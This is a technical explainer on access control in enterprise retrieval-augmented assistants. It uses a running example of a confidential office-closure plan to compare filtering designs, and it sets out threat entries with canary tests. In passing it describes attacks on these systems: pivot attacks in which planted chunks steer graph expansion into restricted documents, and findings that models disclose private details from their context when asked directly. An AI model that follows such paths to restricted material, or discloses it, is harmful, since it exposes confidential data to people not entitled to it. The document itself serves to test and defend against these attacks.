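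Fetching five candidates would rescue post-filtering here, since removing D3 and D4 leaves three. In general, f candidates fill k places only if no more than f − k of them are restricted. The difficulty is choosing f. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* scales it by an inflation factor, rounded up to a whole number:

λ = (chunks in the index) / (chunks in the index that the role may read)

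For the engineer, λ is 6/3 = 2, so the system fetches six candidates instead of three. This works well when permitted chunks are spread evenly through the index, but confidential documents tend to cluster by topic. If the executives have written 40 papers about closing Leeds, all 40 may rank above the onboarding guide in a search about Leeds, even if they are a tiny share of a large index. In conference slides on authorisation, Corkrean (2026) suggests a more flexible rule, which is to check candidates in bulk until the system has the desired number of permitted results or reaches a minimum similarity score.

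### What approximate search does with a filter

A computer can compare a question with six documents exactly, but with millions of chunks, most systems use an approximate index. A common type is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each embedding to some of its near neighbours in layers, with a few long links at the top and many short ones at the bottom. The search starts at the top, follows links to embeddings closer to the question, and moves down a layer at a time. On the bottom layer it keeps a queue of the best candidates so far, typically 5 to 10 times as long as k, and returns the top k.

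Filters interfere with this walk. Suppose the index links D2 to D3 and D3 to D1, but not D2 to D1, and the engineer cannot read D3. If the search may visit only chunks the engineer can read, it gets stuck at D2. If it may pass through D3 without returning it, it finds D1, but D3 takes up a place in the queue. *Don't Stir the Pot!* assumes that the queue must grow by the factor λ for the search to stay as accurate. An engineer who may read 50,000 of a million chunks has a λ of 20, so a queue of 100 grows to 2,000, and the time spent on the bottom layer rises roughly in proportion.

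Index designers have developed ways to address this. ACORN lengthens each chunk's list of neighbours so that the permitted chunks stay connected to one another, and Filtered-DiskANN adds links between chunks with the same label. When a role may read only a small group of chunks, the system can ignore the links and compare the question with every permitted chunk, which is faster at that size. A supplier might describe any of these methods as pre-filtering, so a buyer should check that the search returns no forbidden documents and measure how many permitted ones it misses.

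### Putting the rule in the database

A filter in the assistant's code protects only the queries to which a programmer remembered to add it. Row-level security moves the filter into the database. An administrator attaches a condition to the table of chunks, for example that a row is visible only if its ACL includes one of the asker's groups. The database applies this condition to every query, so a search returns only chunks the asker is allowed to see, even if a programmer forgot to add a filter in the code.

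Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, sorted 118 papers on protecting RAG by what each experiment measured. They record a test of row-level security by Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) in which leakage between tenants fell from 0.2 per cent to zero over 1,000 queries. The difference is about two queries, which could easily be luck. Zero leaks in 1,000 independent tries is also compatible with a true rate as high as 0.3 per cent. The stronger argument for row-level security is that its design removes a step that people forget.

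Row-level security still requires the assistant to pass on the user's identity with each request, because the assistant usually connects to the database through one service account. If it reuses a connection that still carries the previous user's identity, the database will apply that user's permissions. The PostgreSQL database also exempts administrators with full rights and, by default, the owner of the table, so a team that runs its assistant under the owner's account bypasses the protection, possibly without noticing.

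The rule also doesn't determine when the database applies it. Some databases scan an approximate index first and then apply the rule to the results. This is post-filtering inside the database, so the onboarding guide can still be missing from the final results, as before.

### Tenants and separate indexes

Similarity causes leaks between tenants in the same way. Suppose the company also hosts the assistant for a sister firm and keeps both firms' documents in one index. Each firm has an onboarding guide, a travel policy and a holiday notice, so the embedding of a question about one firm's onboarding guide is also close to that of the other firm's guide.

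In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) address this kind of shared system and observe that academic work has largely neglected the problems of real company deployments. Liu and colleagues report that 80 per cent of their cross-tenant probes returned at least one unauthorised chunk before they added their controls, and none did afterwards. That 80 per cent is so far from Budigi and Sirigiri's 0.2 per cent that neither can be assumed to be typical. The rate before controls are added depends on how similar the tenants' documents are, how aggressive the probes are, and what protection the system already had.

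Separate indexes suit tenants well. If two firms share no documents, splitting them duplicates nothing. Roles inside one company are different because they share so much. An index for each of the company's four roles would hold:

| Index | Documents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | D1, D2, D6 | 3 |
| HR | D1, D2, D5, D6 | 4 |
| Finance | D1, D2, D4, D6 | 4 |
| Executives | All six | 6 |

That makes 17 stored documents in place of 6, or 2.8 times the storage. *Don't Stir the Pot!* calls this ratio storage amplification and proposes a way to reduce it. The method first groups documents that have exactly the same readers. D1, D2 and D6 form one block, and D3, D4 and D5 each form their own, so the company stores each of the six documents once. An engineer's search covers one block, and an executive's covers all four.

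Searching many small blocks is slow, so the method copies blocks into other groups' indexes, up to a storage limit the company sets, choosing the copies that save the most search time for the space they use. When no space is left, it merges blocks. Merging takes no extra storage, but it mixes in chunks that some roles aren't allowed to read, so the search has to filter those indexes. To save time, it searches the unmixed indexes first, then uses the score of the weakest result in its current top k to decide whether to explore a mixed index further. In tests where each query came from a single role, the method ran 2.2 to 5.6 times faster than SIEVE and 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than HoneyBee, two earlier ways of splitting an index.

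For a role that can read most of the collection, one shared index with post-filtering is more efficient than a separate index, because there is little to filter out. The company might reasonably give engineers their own small index and let executives search the shared one.

Separate indexes also need reliable query routing. If the system sends an engineer's question to the executives' index and that index does not check who is asking, the engineer can retrieve documents meant only for executives.

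| Design | Restricted text that reaches the model in the example | Permitted documents found, out of 3 | Speed | Documents stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | D3 and D4 | 1 | Fast | 6 |
| Post-filtering | None, if the filter runs before context assembly | 1 from three candidates, 3 from five | Slows as the restricted share grows | 6 |
| Pre-filtering | None | 3 with exact search, possibly fewer with approximate search | Depends on how well the index handles filters | 6, plus labels |
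| Row-level security | None, if the database knows who is asking | As for pre- or post-filtering, depending on when the database applies the rule | The same, plus the cost of the rule | 6, plus labels |
| Separate index for each role | None, if the question goes to the right index | 3 | Fastest | 17 |

Pre-filtering backed by row-level security is the sensible default for most internal assistants. Separate indexes for each tenant are also worth having, because they limit the damage when the filter fails.

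### Does post-filtering leak?

Post-filtering keeps the documents it removes out of the model's context window if it runs before the results are sent to the model. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to an open-source permission system, recommends this order, with the check after retrieval and before the model. Pan (2026), in *Vector Store Access Control*, calls post-filtering "security theater", arguing that the documents are "already in the model's context window" by the time the filter runs. But the teams Pan describes filter the results before sending them to the model, so the removed documents never enter the context.

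The strongest number supporting Pan's position comes from Rohith Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026). Liu and colleagues report in their main text that retrieving first and filtering afterwards "still exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries". Their appendix calls this figure a "structural leak rate", defined as unauthorised chunks retrieved. It lists leaks in the answers separately, at 41.3 and 29.5 per cent, which Namboothiri measured by matching keywords.

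A system can retrieve a chunk and then remove it before the model reads it, so the 86.1 per cent figure does not measure how often the model read forbidden text. The leaked answers suggest that forbidden text reached a model somewhere in the experiment, although a keyword can also match a permitted document. The appendix does not link those answers to a version with a filter in front of the model, so neither they nor the 86.1 per cent figure shows that post-filtering exposes forbidden text to the model.

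The high rate of retrieval is also unsurprising, because it mostly reflects how the index mixes permitted and restricted documents. The engineer is allowed to read three of the company's six documents, so only one of the 20 possible sets of three contains nothing restricted. A search that picked three documents at random would retrieve something restricted for her 19 times out of 20.

Counting retrieval as a leak makes sense under a stricter rule. In a related overview, Namboothiri defines authorisation-first retrieval as treating permission as a precondition for deciding which chunks the search may consider. Post-filtering breaks that rule even when it removes every forbidden chunk. *Authorization Before Retrieval (2026)* argues for the same order and for keeping permission decisions outside the language model. Checking permission first also has a practical benefit, because a retrieved chunk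 passes through software that may have its own logs, caches and error reports. The risk these pose to the company's text is different from the risk of a model disclosing the plan to an engineer.

Finding out what the model received requires inspecting its context. Liu (2026), a different Liu from the survey's, did this in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* for a personal assistant that talks to its owner and to other people, individually and in groups. The assistant labels each remembered fact with the people who were present when it received the fact, and may use the fact later only if everyone now in the conversation was present then. The rule corresponds to an ACL check for a group of readers.

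Liu generated 10,000 artificial histories and compared several ways of choosing five remembered items for the model. One method, the post-filter, ranked 20 candidates regardless of permission, then dropped the forbidden ones before assembling the context, and none of its contexts contained a forbidden item. Search without any permission rule put 220,385 forbidden items into 82,266 of its 100,000 contexts, or 82 per cent, which people may compare with Namboothiri's 86.1.

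| Study | What it counted | Without the protection | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namboothiri, as Liu and colleagues record it | Queries that retrieved an unauthorised chunk | 86.1% | 0% |
| Liu | Contexts that contained a forbidden item | 82% | 0%, including with a post-filter |

The two results are compatible because Namboothiri counted chunks before the filter removed them, and Liu counted what remained. Liu's count of zero was predictable, since a filter that removes every forbidden item leaves none. The result confirms that the code worked. Liu used artificial histories and searched by matching words instead of embeddings, but neither choice weakens that conclusion much.

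They matter more for Liu's results on recall. Post-filtering found 97.2 per cent of the relevant permitted items, the same share as checking permission before ranking. Unrestricted search found 67.4 per cent, because facts about other people took up places in the list, as D3 and D4 did in the Leeds example. But Liu added at most eight distracting facts to a question, too few to fill a list of 20, whereas forty papers about the Leeds closure could fill one.

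When they do, the shortage itself reveals information. An engineer who has heard a rumour could ask the same question about two offices. If the question about Manchester returns three sources and the one about Leeds returns only one, she may guess that there is a document about Leeds she isn't allowed to see. Fetching until there are enough permitted results hides most of that difference, although the extra time may still be noticeable.

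Pan's objection does hold for filters applied later in the pipeline. If the system checks only the finished answer, the model has already read D3 by the time the check runs. It might tell the engineer that her recruits "should expect to be based in Manchester by the summer", and a filter that searches for the closure plan's wording would miss this. Liu makes the same point about redacting responses.

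The permission check can also come too late in the middle of the pipeline. Many systems use a second model to reorder the search results, and if that model runs before the check, it processes D3. If an outside supplier hosts the model, the plan has left the company, even if the final answer reveals none of it. In agent-based RAG, the search results may go straight back to the model that called the search tool, so the check has to run inside the tool. Retries and backup models also need the check, and Liu treats each as a new call whose context has to pass it again.

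Post-filtering leaks to the model only when something reads the text before the filter runs. It is still the weaker default, because it loses permitted results and relies on nobody later adding a model before the filter.

Combining the two filters avoids much of the trade-off. Corkrean recommends applying a filter that needs little compute before the search, such as one on the organisation, and then running a live permission check on each remaining candidate. The same check closes the gap in A1.

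### When retrieval follows links

Some systems go on collecting text after the search has finished. They keep a knowledge graph, a network of the people, places and things that the documents mention, and follow its links from the retrieved chunks to related material. This helps with questions that no single document answers. It can also undo the work of a perfect filter, as the new starters' question shows:

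1. The pre-filtered search returns D2, D1 and D6, all of which the engineer may read.
2. The holiday notice, D2, mentions the Leeds office, so the software moves to the graph's entry for that office.
3. The entry links to every document that mentions the office, including D3 and D4.
4. The software adds text from D3 and D4 to the context.

*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) calls this a pivot and shows that it causes leaks that similarity search alone does not. The paper defines four measures. Retrieval Pivot Risk is the probability of a leak, Leakage@k measures its size, and the Amplification Factor compares that size with the leakage from ordinary vector search. Pivot Depth is the distance to the first item the user isn't allowed to see. In the Leeds example the depth is two links, from the notice to the office and from the office to the plan.

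Liu and colleagues report that Thornton's defence cut Retrieval Pivot Risk from 0.95 to zero across three document collections. Xu and colleagues describe the defence as a permission check at every step through the graph. The 0.95 applies to the systems Thornton built and attacked, so it is not an estimate of the chance that a company's own assistant leaks. Of the 118 papers Liu and colleagues assessed, only one gave them little concern about the evaluation's independence, because researchers nearly always test their own defences. Still, the mechanism is easy to understand, and a team can check its own system for it in an afternoon.

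The defence also relies on accurate labels, and Liu and colleagues note that such defences remain vulnerable when 5 to 10 per cent of the labels are wrong.

Thornton's attackers can exploit the links by adding as few as 10 to 20 chunks. An outsider who could get text into the index might write harmless-looking notes that rank well and mention the right names, so that the software follows them into restricted material. That variant belongs in group D of the library. The Leeds engineer needs no planted text, because the holiday notice already makes the connection.

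Checking only the final list of documents would keep D3's text out of the context, but the path to those documents can still reveal information from D3. Suppose the closure plan (D3) lists a warehouse in Wakefield as the staff's new location. If the software reaches the warehouse's public address page through the plan, the assistant may start mentioning Wakefield whenever somebody asks about Leeds. The engineer then learns of a connection that appears only in the plan, even though every document in the context is permitted. A check at each step prevents this because the software never goes through D3.

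The graph's own contents also need permissions. A link recording that the Leeds office closes in June contains a fact from D3, and a summary of everything known about the office might draw on D2, D3 and D4. Liu gives four options for such derived text. The system can keep a separate version for each set of readers, restrict the combined version to people who may read all its sources, let an authorised person release a particular item, or not create the text at all.

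A combined Leeds summary would be restricted to executives, which would hide the holiday closure from engineers along with the secret one. Separate versions are better here because engineers can keep a summary based on D2. Where the text can't be split, restricting it to people who can read every source is still more useful than refusing to create it. In Liu's small comparison, restricted items remained available to the right people in all eight cases, while a blanket refusal left none available.

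### Entries A2 to A4

In A2, the filter is simply missing. How much this can expose depends on what the indexing software has copied. In an engineering post on SharePoint, Microsoft (2026) warns against giving that software the Sites.Read.All permission, which lets it read every site in the organisation. Microsoft's own pipeline uses a list of approved sites, so a mistake in the index can expose only content from those sites.

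| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A2, Restricted neighbour in a shared index |
| Preconditions | One index holds chunks with different permitted readers, and at least one route to the search applies no permission rule |
| Actor and permissions | An engineer who may read D1, D2 and D6, cannot write to the index, and sees only her own answers. She needs no skill and no hostile intent |
| Trigger | She asks, "Which office do new starters in Leeds report to?" |
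| Path through the pipeline | The search ranks all six documents; it returns D3 and D4 with D2 (point of failure); all three enter the context; the model answers from them |
| Harm | Staff in Leeds learn of the closure before the company has decided how to tell them |
| Controls | Prevent: pre-filter on the ACL stored with each chunk, and enforce the same rule through row-level security. Limit: copy only approved sites into the index, and give each tenant its own. Detect: log the identifiers of the chunks in each context and compare them with the asker's permissions |
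| Test | Put a canary in a dummy document that only executives may read. Ask for its topic from an executive's account and confirm that the chunk reaches the context. Ask again from an engineer's account through every route, including any agent or programming interface. Fail if the chunk reaches the context once |
| Evidence | Experiments: Liu on artificial histories, and Arceo and Narsing on tenants. OWASP LLM08:2025 (LLM09:2026) supports the category |
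| Owner | The team that runs the index |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if anyone adds a new route to the search |

A3 applies to systems that do have a filter. The assistant's developers are usually responsible for addressing A3, and the team that runs the index may never learn that they have added a reordering model that runs before the permission check.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A3, Filter applied too late |
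| Preconditions | The search ignores permissions, and the system removes restricted text only after a model has received it |
| Actor and permissions | The same engineer, with the same permissions |
| Trigger | She asks, "Which office do new starters in Leeds report to?" |
| Path through the pipeline | The search returns D3; a reordering model or the answering model receives it before any permission check (point of failure); the output filter removes D3's exact wording; a paraphrase reaches the engineer |
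| Harm | The engineer learns of the closure. If a supplier hosts the model, the company has also sent the plan outside |
| Controls | Prevent: check every chunk before the first model call, and again on retries. Limit: keep rejected chunks out of logs, and fetch more candidates so that a gap doesn't hint at hidden documents. Detect: scan the input to every model for canaries |
| Test | Put a canary in a dummy document that only executives may read, and confirm that the search finds it. Ask for its topic from an engineer's account and record the input to every model. Fail if the canary appears in any input, even if the answer is clean. Then add 40 restricted dummy documents on the same topic and one permitted document with the answer. Fail if the permitted document does not reach the context |
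| Evidence | Reasoning from the design. Liu's experiment supports the control: a filter placed before context assembly let no forbidden item through |
| Owner | The team that develops the assistant |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the team adds or moves a model in the pipeline |

A4 applies only if the software expands its results after the search, whether through a knowledge graph or a simpler feature, such as fetching every document that a retrieved page links to.

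| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A4, Graph expansion past a permission boundary |
| Preconditions | The system follows links from retrieved chunks to other text, and does not check permission at each step |
| Actor and permissions | The same engineer, with the same permissions |
| Trigger | She asks a question that retrieves a permitted document linked to a restricted one |
| Path through the pipeline | The filtered search returns D2; the software follows its mention of the Leeds office to D3 without a check (point of failure); D3 enters the context; the model answers from it |
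| Harm | The engineer learns of the closure, or of a connection that only the plan makes |
| Controls | Prevent: check the asker's permission for every document, link and summary before following or returning it. Limit: cap the number of steps, and keep separate summaries for separate sets of readers. Detect: log the path that brought each chunk into the context |
| Test | Create a permitted and a restricted dummy document that share an invented name, with a canary in the restricted one. Ask about the permitted document from an executive's account and confirm that expansion brings in the canary. Ask again from an engineer's account. Fail if the canary reaches the context or the logged path passes through the restricted document |
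| Evidence | Laboratory attacks by Thornton on three document collections |
| Owner | The team that builds the knowledge graph |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the software starts to follow a new type of link |

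## Restricted content reached by vague or indirect questions

In group A, the permission check is missing, outdated or too late. In group B, the system checks on time and often works as designed, but it relies on wrong information: someone has given too many people access to a document, a chunk lacks a sensitivity label, or a filter has misclassified what a question is about.

### What a vague question retrieves

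An engineer in Leeds comes back from two weeks' leave and asks the assistant, "Anything I should know about Leeds?"

While she was away, the company's collection gained a seventh document, D7, the minutes of a facilities meeting. They cover a broken boiler, parking costs and desk moves, but also quote the closure plan, which says the Leeds office will close in June. The minute-taker meant the minutes for facilities managers and executives but saved them in a folder that all staff can read.

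The embedding model from the previous section uses three numbers, one each for offices, money, and people joining, moving or leaving. The earlier question about new starters had the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6). The new question could concern any of the three subjects, so suppose its embedding is (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). The minutes also touch on all three, and their embedding is (0.48, 0.6, 0.64).

| Document | Cosine with "Which office do new starters in Leeds report to?" | Cosine with "Anything I should know about Leeds?" | Does the ACL let the engineer read it? |
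|---|---|---|---|
| D7 Facilities minutes | 0.77 | 0.95 | Yes, by mistake |
| D3 Leeds closure plan | 0.96 | 0.93 | No |
| D4 Leeds lease invoice | 0.64 | 0.73 | No |
| D1 Onboarding guide | 0.48 | 0.73 | Yes |
| D2 Holiday notice | 0.80 | 0.67 | Yes |
| D6 Travel policy | 0.22 | 0.51 | Yes |
| D5 Salary bands | 0.00 | 0.33 | No |

The salary bands score 0 for the question about new starters because they have nothing in common with it. The vague question overlaps with every document, so its lowest score is 0.33. D7 ranks first for the vague question because its minutes cover three subjects and the question could be about any of them.

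Pre-filtering leaves D1, D2, D6 and D7, and with k set to 3 the model receives D7, D1 and D2. The question about new starters would also retrieve D7, but only because this collection is tiny. In a real index, dozens of pages about joining the company would rank above it.

The wording also affects the answer the model writes, because a user who asks for "anything I should know" is asking the model to pick out what is important. Given an onboarding guide, a holiday notice and a record that the office will close in June, a competent model will start with the closure.

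Many systems widen the search further through query rewriting, in which a language model turns the user's question into one or more searches. It might turn the engineer's question into "Leeds office announcements", "Leeds staffing changes" and "Leeds closure or relocation", even though the engineer never mentioned a closure. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a related problem for assistants that query databases, where answering a question about the status of a service may require operational, inventory and support records that the question doesn't name.

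If the system makes m searches and keeps k chunks from each, up to m × k chunks can enter the context. Suppose that 1 per cent of the chunks an employee can read are there by mistake. If the system drew n chunks at random, the chance of including at least one of these would be:

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

That is about 10 per cent for 10 chunks and 39 per cent for 50. Neither figure is a forecast, because real searches don't draw chunks at random, but each extra search is another chance to find a mistake. Rewriting a search does not give the engineer new permissions, as long as every rewritten search carries her identity.

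### A correct filter and a wrong permission

D7's ACL grants access to "everyone", so the filter correctly returns it. Row-level security and a live check with the document store also let it through, because the store holds the same mistaken permission.

The leakage condition R(q, D) ∩ S_u ≠ ∅ misses the problem too. S_u, the set of documents the engineer may not read, is still {D3, D4, D5}, and the search returned none of them. Detecting the error requires a second list, Intended(d), of the people the owner wants to read the document. Oversharing occurs when some user u satisfies:

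u ∈ ACL(d) but u ∉ Intended(d)

No system stores Intended(d). The minute-taker knows it, and it may also appear as a "do not circulate" note at the top of the document.

Before the company had an assistant, this mistake might have done no harm for years. To find the closure, an engineer would have had to open the facilities site, choose the right folder and read past the part about the boiler. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* describes the same change with an HR site shared with "Everyone except external users". People may not notice the site while they have to navigate to it. Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office documents and email, grants no new access in this example, but once the company deploys it, the site's content appears as soon as someone's question matches it.

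Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, similarly argues in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) that companies built their permission systems on the assumption that enough friction would deter a curious person, but AI agents don't get tired. The TikTok is a sketch about an employee who asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. The employee is fictional, but Bargury says his company has seen many cases of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had it.

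He gives no names or numbers, and Zenity sells software that monitors agents. Microsoft, which also sells tools for cleaning up oversharing, calls it one of the most common risks in Copilot deployments. IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* cites a Gartner survey in which oversharing led 40 per cent of organisations to delay Copilot by three months or more. That shows how seriously companies take the risk, but not how often an employee learns something by accident. The mechanism needs little proof because it follows from how search normally works.

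### Judging a question by its wording

Some designers filter questions to try to stop sensitive requests before the search begins. The Monday question would get past such a filter, and other questions contain even fewer clues. Suppose the engineer asks, "Should I sign a two-year lease on a flat near the Leeds office?" The closure plan is the most relevant document in the company, but nothing in her question refers to it.

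Byun, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise*, measured how much a missing name matters. Their system writes engineering reports for the Korean car industry and sometimes asks an outside language model for background. A filter first decides whether the question is safe to send outside the company. Automotive engineers, with help from a language model, wrote three kinds of question to train and test it:

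- General questions, such as why a public crash test was introduced.
- Easy sensitive questions, which name a confidential project.
- Hard sensitive questions, which leave the name out. One asks why a door bracket has to move and what is wrong with its present position, which reveals a design weakness.

The filter is a small language model fine-tuned on 2,340 of these questions. It caught 99.01 per cent of the sensitive questions (its recall) when they were all of the easy kind. Recall fell to 74.35 per cent when the researchers added the hard ones to the test set.

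The second figure, 74.35 per cent, overstates how well the filter handles the hard questions, which don't name a project, because it also counts the easy ones. The filter caught 142 of 191 questions, of which 101 were easy and 90 were hard. If those 142 included the 100 easy questions it had caught before, it caught only 42 of the hard ones, or 47 per cent.

An expert who labelled the same mixed set did little better than the filter, with a recall of 76.44 per cent (146 of 191). The expert also wrongly flagged 11 of the 103 safe questions, while the filter wrongly flagged 3. A larger model might improve on both, but the expert's result suggests that some questions don't contain the information needed to label them correctly. For example, whether a bracket's position is secret depends on what the company has published.

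Byun and colleagues' filter protects questions sent outside the company, while the Leeds assistant has to protect documents from some of the organisation's own staff. The filter's task is easier because it can judge a question's sensitivity once for everybody. An assistant for staff has to judge it separately for an engineer, an HR officer and an executive.

### Learned filters for roles

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tried to filter by role. It gives a language model a written description of the user's role and a few worked examples, then asks the model whether a question is within that role. It also adds the role to the search, checks the answer against the retrieved text and applies a second role filter to the finished answer.

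The documents were 603 spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, each labelled with the kinds of character that may use it. The test had 389 questions, of which the system was supposed to block 261 and allow 128. The researchers compared the system with a static filter, which matches the user's role against the labels exactly.

They scored both systems with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of blocked questions that deserved it:

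F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ARBITER scored 0.89 with the best of four language models. The static filter scored between 0.93 and 0.94, depending on which model wrote the answers. The published precision and recall imply a large difference in what got through, despite the similar scores.

| Filter, with the same answering model | F1 | Forbidden questions that got through, of 261 | Permitted questions blocked, of 128 |
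|---|---|---|---|
| ARBITER | 0.89 | About 24 | About 35 |
| Static | 0.93 | About 5 | About 32 |

The learned filter let through nearly five times as many. The comparison also favours the learned filter more than a test on a company's documents would. Spells are public knowledge, so the model could sometimes answer a forbidden question from its training even after the static filter had withheld the document, and the researchers counted that as an error. This could not happen with the Leeds closure plan, which is not in any model's training data.

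False alarms would matter more in a company than in this test, where two-thirds of the questions were forbidden. If staff asked 10,000 questions and 100 of them were forbidden, then at ARBITER's rates the filter would stop 91 of those and also refuse about 2,700 of the 9,900 permitted ones. Only about 3 per cent of its refusals would be correct, and staff would soon stop using the assistant.

The second filter helps. With the best model, recall was 0.60 when filtering only questions, 0.87 when filtering only answers, and 0.91 when filtering both. An answer contains more evidence than a question because it includes the secret, if there is one. But another model had a recall of 0.85 on questions and only 0.44 on answers, so a team can't assume that one position is always better.

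*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) added explicit access rules to two collections of database questions, giving each database four roles that may see different tables and columns. A conventional program worked out the right decision for every question, and language models then tried to reach the same decisions from the written rules.

When one model both judged the request and wrote the database query, its F1 score for refusals was between 0.55 and 0.83 without worked examples. The score rose to between 0.82 and 0.88 when one model wrote the query and another checked it against the rules. Adding worked examples to this two-step setup lowered the score for all four models on both collections. Longer and more complex rules made every setup less reliable.

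The models in these two studies are small, old, or both by the standards of late 2026, and a current one would probably make fewer errors. The strongest argument against using a model for this job still comes from Klisura and colleagues' experiment, where the conventional program got every answer right by definition. If a company has written rules and reliable data, code can apply the rules exactly and with very little computation.

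### When there are no labels to check

The case for a learned filter is stronger where no reliable labels exist. Lorenzo and colleagues argue that exact classifications take a lot of work to keep up to date and are imperfect anyway, whereas an administrator can change a role by editing a description. A static filter would let D7 through every time, but a language model might identify its sentence about the closure as something a company would not want to announce through facilities minutes.

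A model that classifies a passage as confidential from its text alone is guessing, because the text may not contain that information. For example, "The Leeds office will close in June" is confidential in March and common knowledge after the announcement in May, but the wording stays the same. Someone has to record the change in status, and that person could correct the access control list (ACL).

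A sensible compromise is to let a learned filter remove chunks that the ACL allows, but never admit chunks that the ACL forbids. If the filter misses D7, protection is no worse than with the ACL alone, but if it wrongly removes the holiday notice, the engineer loses an answer. Running the filter on documents as they enter the index is better still, because a person can review what it flags. Documents also contain more evidence than questions do, and the filter runs once per document instead of at every search.

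Two other approaches leave restricted text in the context and try to control what the model does with it. The more ambitious, *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), alters the model's internal activations while it writes, according to the user's permission level. In tests on medical records, between 0 and 2.5 per cent of answers leaked restricted information. In principle, the model could then tell an engineer about the boiler but leave out the closure, a distinction that a document-level ACL cannot make. But the training used about 3,000 questions and answers for each permission level, and a company that knew its documents well enough to write those would already have found D7.

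The simpler approach is to instruct the model not to disclose certain information. *TRAP* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on tasks that required private details from a document, such as a passport number for a booking, and then asked for those details directly. Most models disclosed them most of the time. These models are meant to answer plain questions about documents, so the result is less damning than it sounds. More usefully, the paper found that instructions to withhold the details reduced leaks but also made the models worse at the task. Replacing each detail with a key before the model saw it largely prevented leaks and kept performance close to normal. This is easy to do with a passport number, but a fact such as an office closure can be worded in many ways, so keeping it out of the context means withholding the passage.

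### The Copilot email fault

Label checks can also fail when the labels are correct, as Microsoft found in early 2026. Microsoft documents two checks for content that Copilot uses. The user must have permission to open the item, and an administrator can add a data loss prevention rule that stops Copilot from processing items with a chosen sensitivity label, such as Confidential, even for users with permission.

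According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was using emails labelled confidential. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders appeared to be unaffected, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. John, writing in Fortune in December, also reports that Microsoft acknowledged the error and said it had addressed it.

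The permission check worked, because the emails were in the users' own folders, but the label check failed. According to BBC reporting cited in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026), Microsoft said nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, but Copilot should have excluded the protected content. NHS England, whose IT support site carried a notice about the fault, said the emails stayed with their authors and no patient data was exposed.

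The fault is good evidence that a label check can stop working in one part of a system without anyone telling the people who rely on it. The "confidential emails exposed" headlines overstate the fault, because it provides little evidence that assistants leak secrets between colleagues. Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages regularly end up in Sent Items, so this should have been an easy case to test.

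A second gap came from the software's design. itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, a copy of a Microsoft notice, explains that the software looked up a file's label from its address in Microsoft's cloud storage. A file on a laptop had no such address, so the rule did not cover it. Techzine's *Copilot krijgt minder toegang tot gevoelige Office-documenten* confirms that Copilot could analyse these local files even where the company had strict rules, and says Microsoft planned to close the gap between late March and late April 2026.

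A check fails open if it admits content when it cannot find a label, and fails closed if it withholds that content. Which one happens often depends on how the rule is worded. "Leave out anything labelled Confidential" admits an unlabelled chunk, while "include only what is labelled Public or Internal" excludes it.

Chunks in a RAG index can lose their document's label, for example if the software copies it only to the first chunk or doesn't read the part of the file that contains it. A rule that fails open then treats the unlabelled chunks as unrestricted, even though their sensitivity is unknown. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) warns administrators that even a correct label has no effect unless a rule checks it.

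### What the controls cost

Correcting permissions is the only control that removes the cause of the D7 leak. Microsoft's oversharing guidance recommends scanning for content that is widely accessible, unlabelled or shared more broadly than its sensitivity justifies, starting with the sites that matter most. Site owners then have to decide who should keep access. Microsoft rates both the effort and the effect on users as medium, because people who relied on broad permissions lose them. This work is ongoing, because new files, group members and sharing links recreate the problem.

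A scan for files that everyone can read will list D7 alongside the travel policy and thousands of other harmless documents. The index offers a way to sort that list. The company can use each restricted chunk as a search query and look only at chunks that all staff may read. For D3, the results are:

| Document open to all staff | Cosine with D3 |
|---|---|
| D7 Facilities minutes | 0.80 |
| D1 Onboarding guide | 0.64 |
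| D2 Holiday notice | 0.60 |
| D6 Travel policy | 0.17 |

The minutes rank highest, so a reviewer can read them first. This is a suggestion based on how the search works, and it cannot be relied on to catch a short quotation in a long chunk. The reviewers must also have permission to read D3.

During the review, the company can keep risky sites out of the index. Office365ITPros recommends Restricted Content Discovery, a Microsoft setting that hides chosen sites from Copilot. This takes minutes, but it also hides the sites' useful documents from people who are allowed to search them.

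Denying access by default closes the gap for unlabelled chunks, but it also hides many harmless documents. Suppose the company has 10,000 documents, 3,000 of them unlabelled, and 2 per cent of the unlabelled ones are sensitive. Allowing access by default would expose 60 sensitive documents, while denying it would hide those 60 along with 2,940 harmless ones. Staff who can't find their own work will be tempted to label everything Internal, which would expose the 60 again and make them look deliberately classified. The company can reduce this temptation by giving low-risk folders a default label and reviewing the most searched-for unlabelled documents first.

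Software can also find some sensitive content without labels. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports a planned control for Cowork, another Microsoft AI product, with an estimated release in January 2027. Microsoft's existing detectors look for information such as credit card and passport numbers. Such detectors are well suited to finding a payroll file but would probably miss a plain sentence about closing an office.

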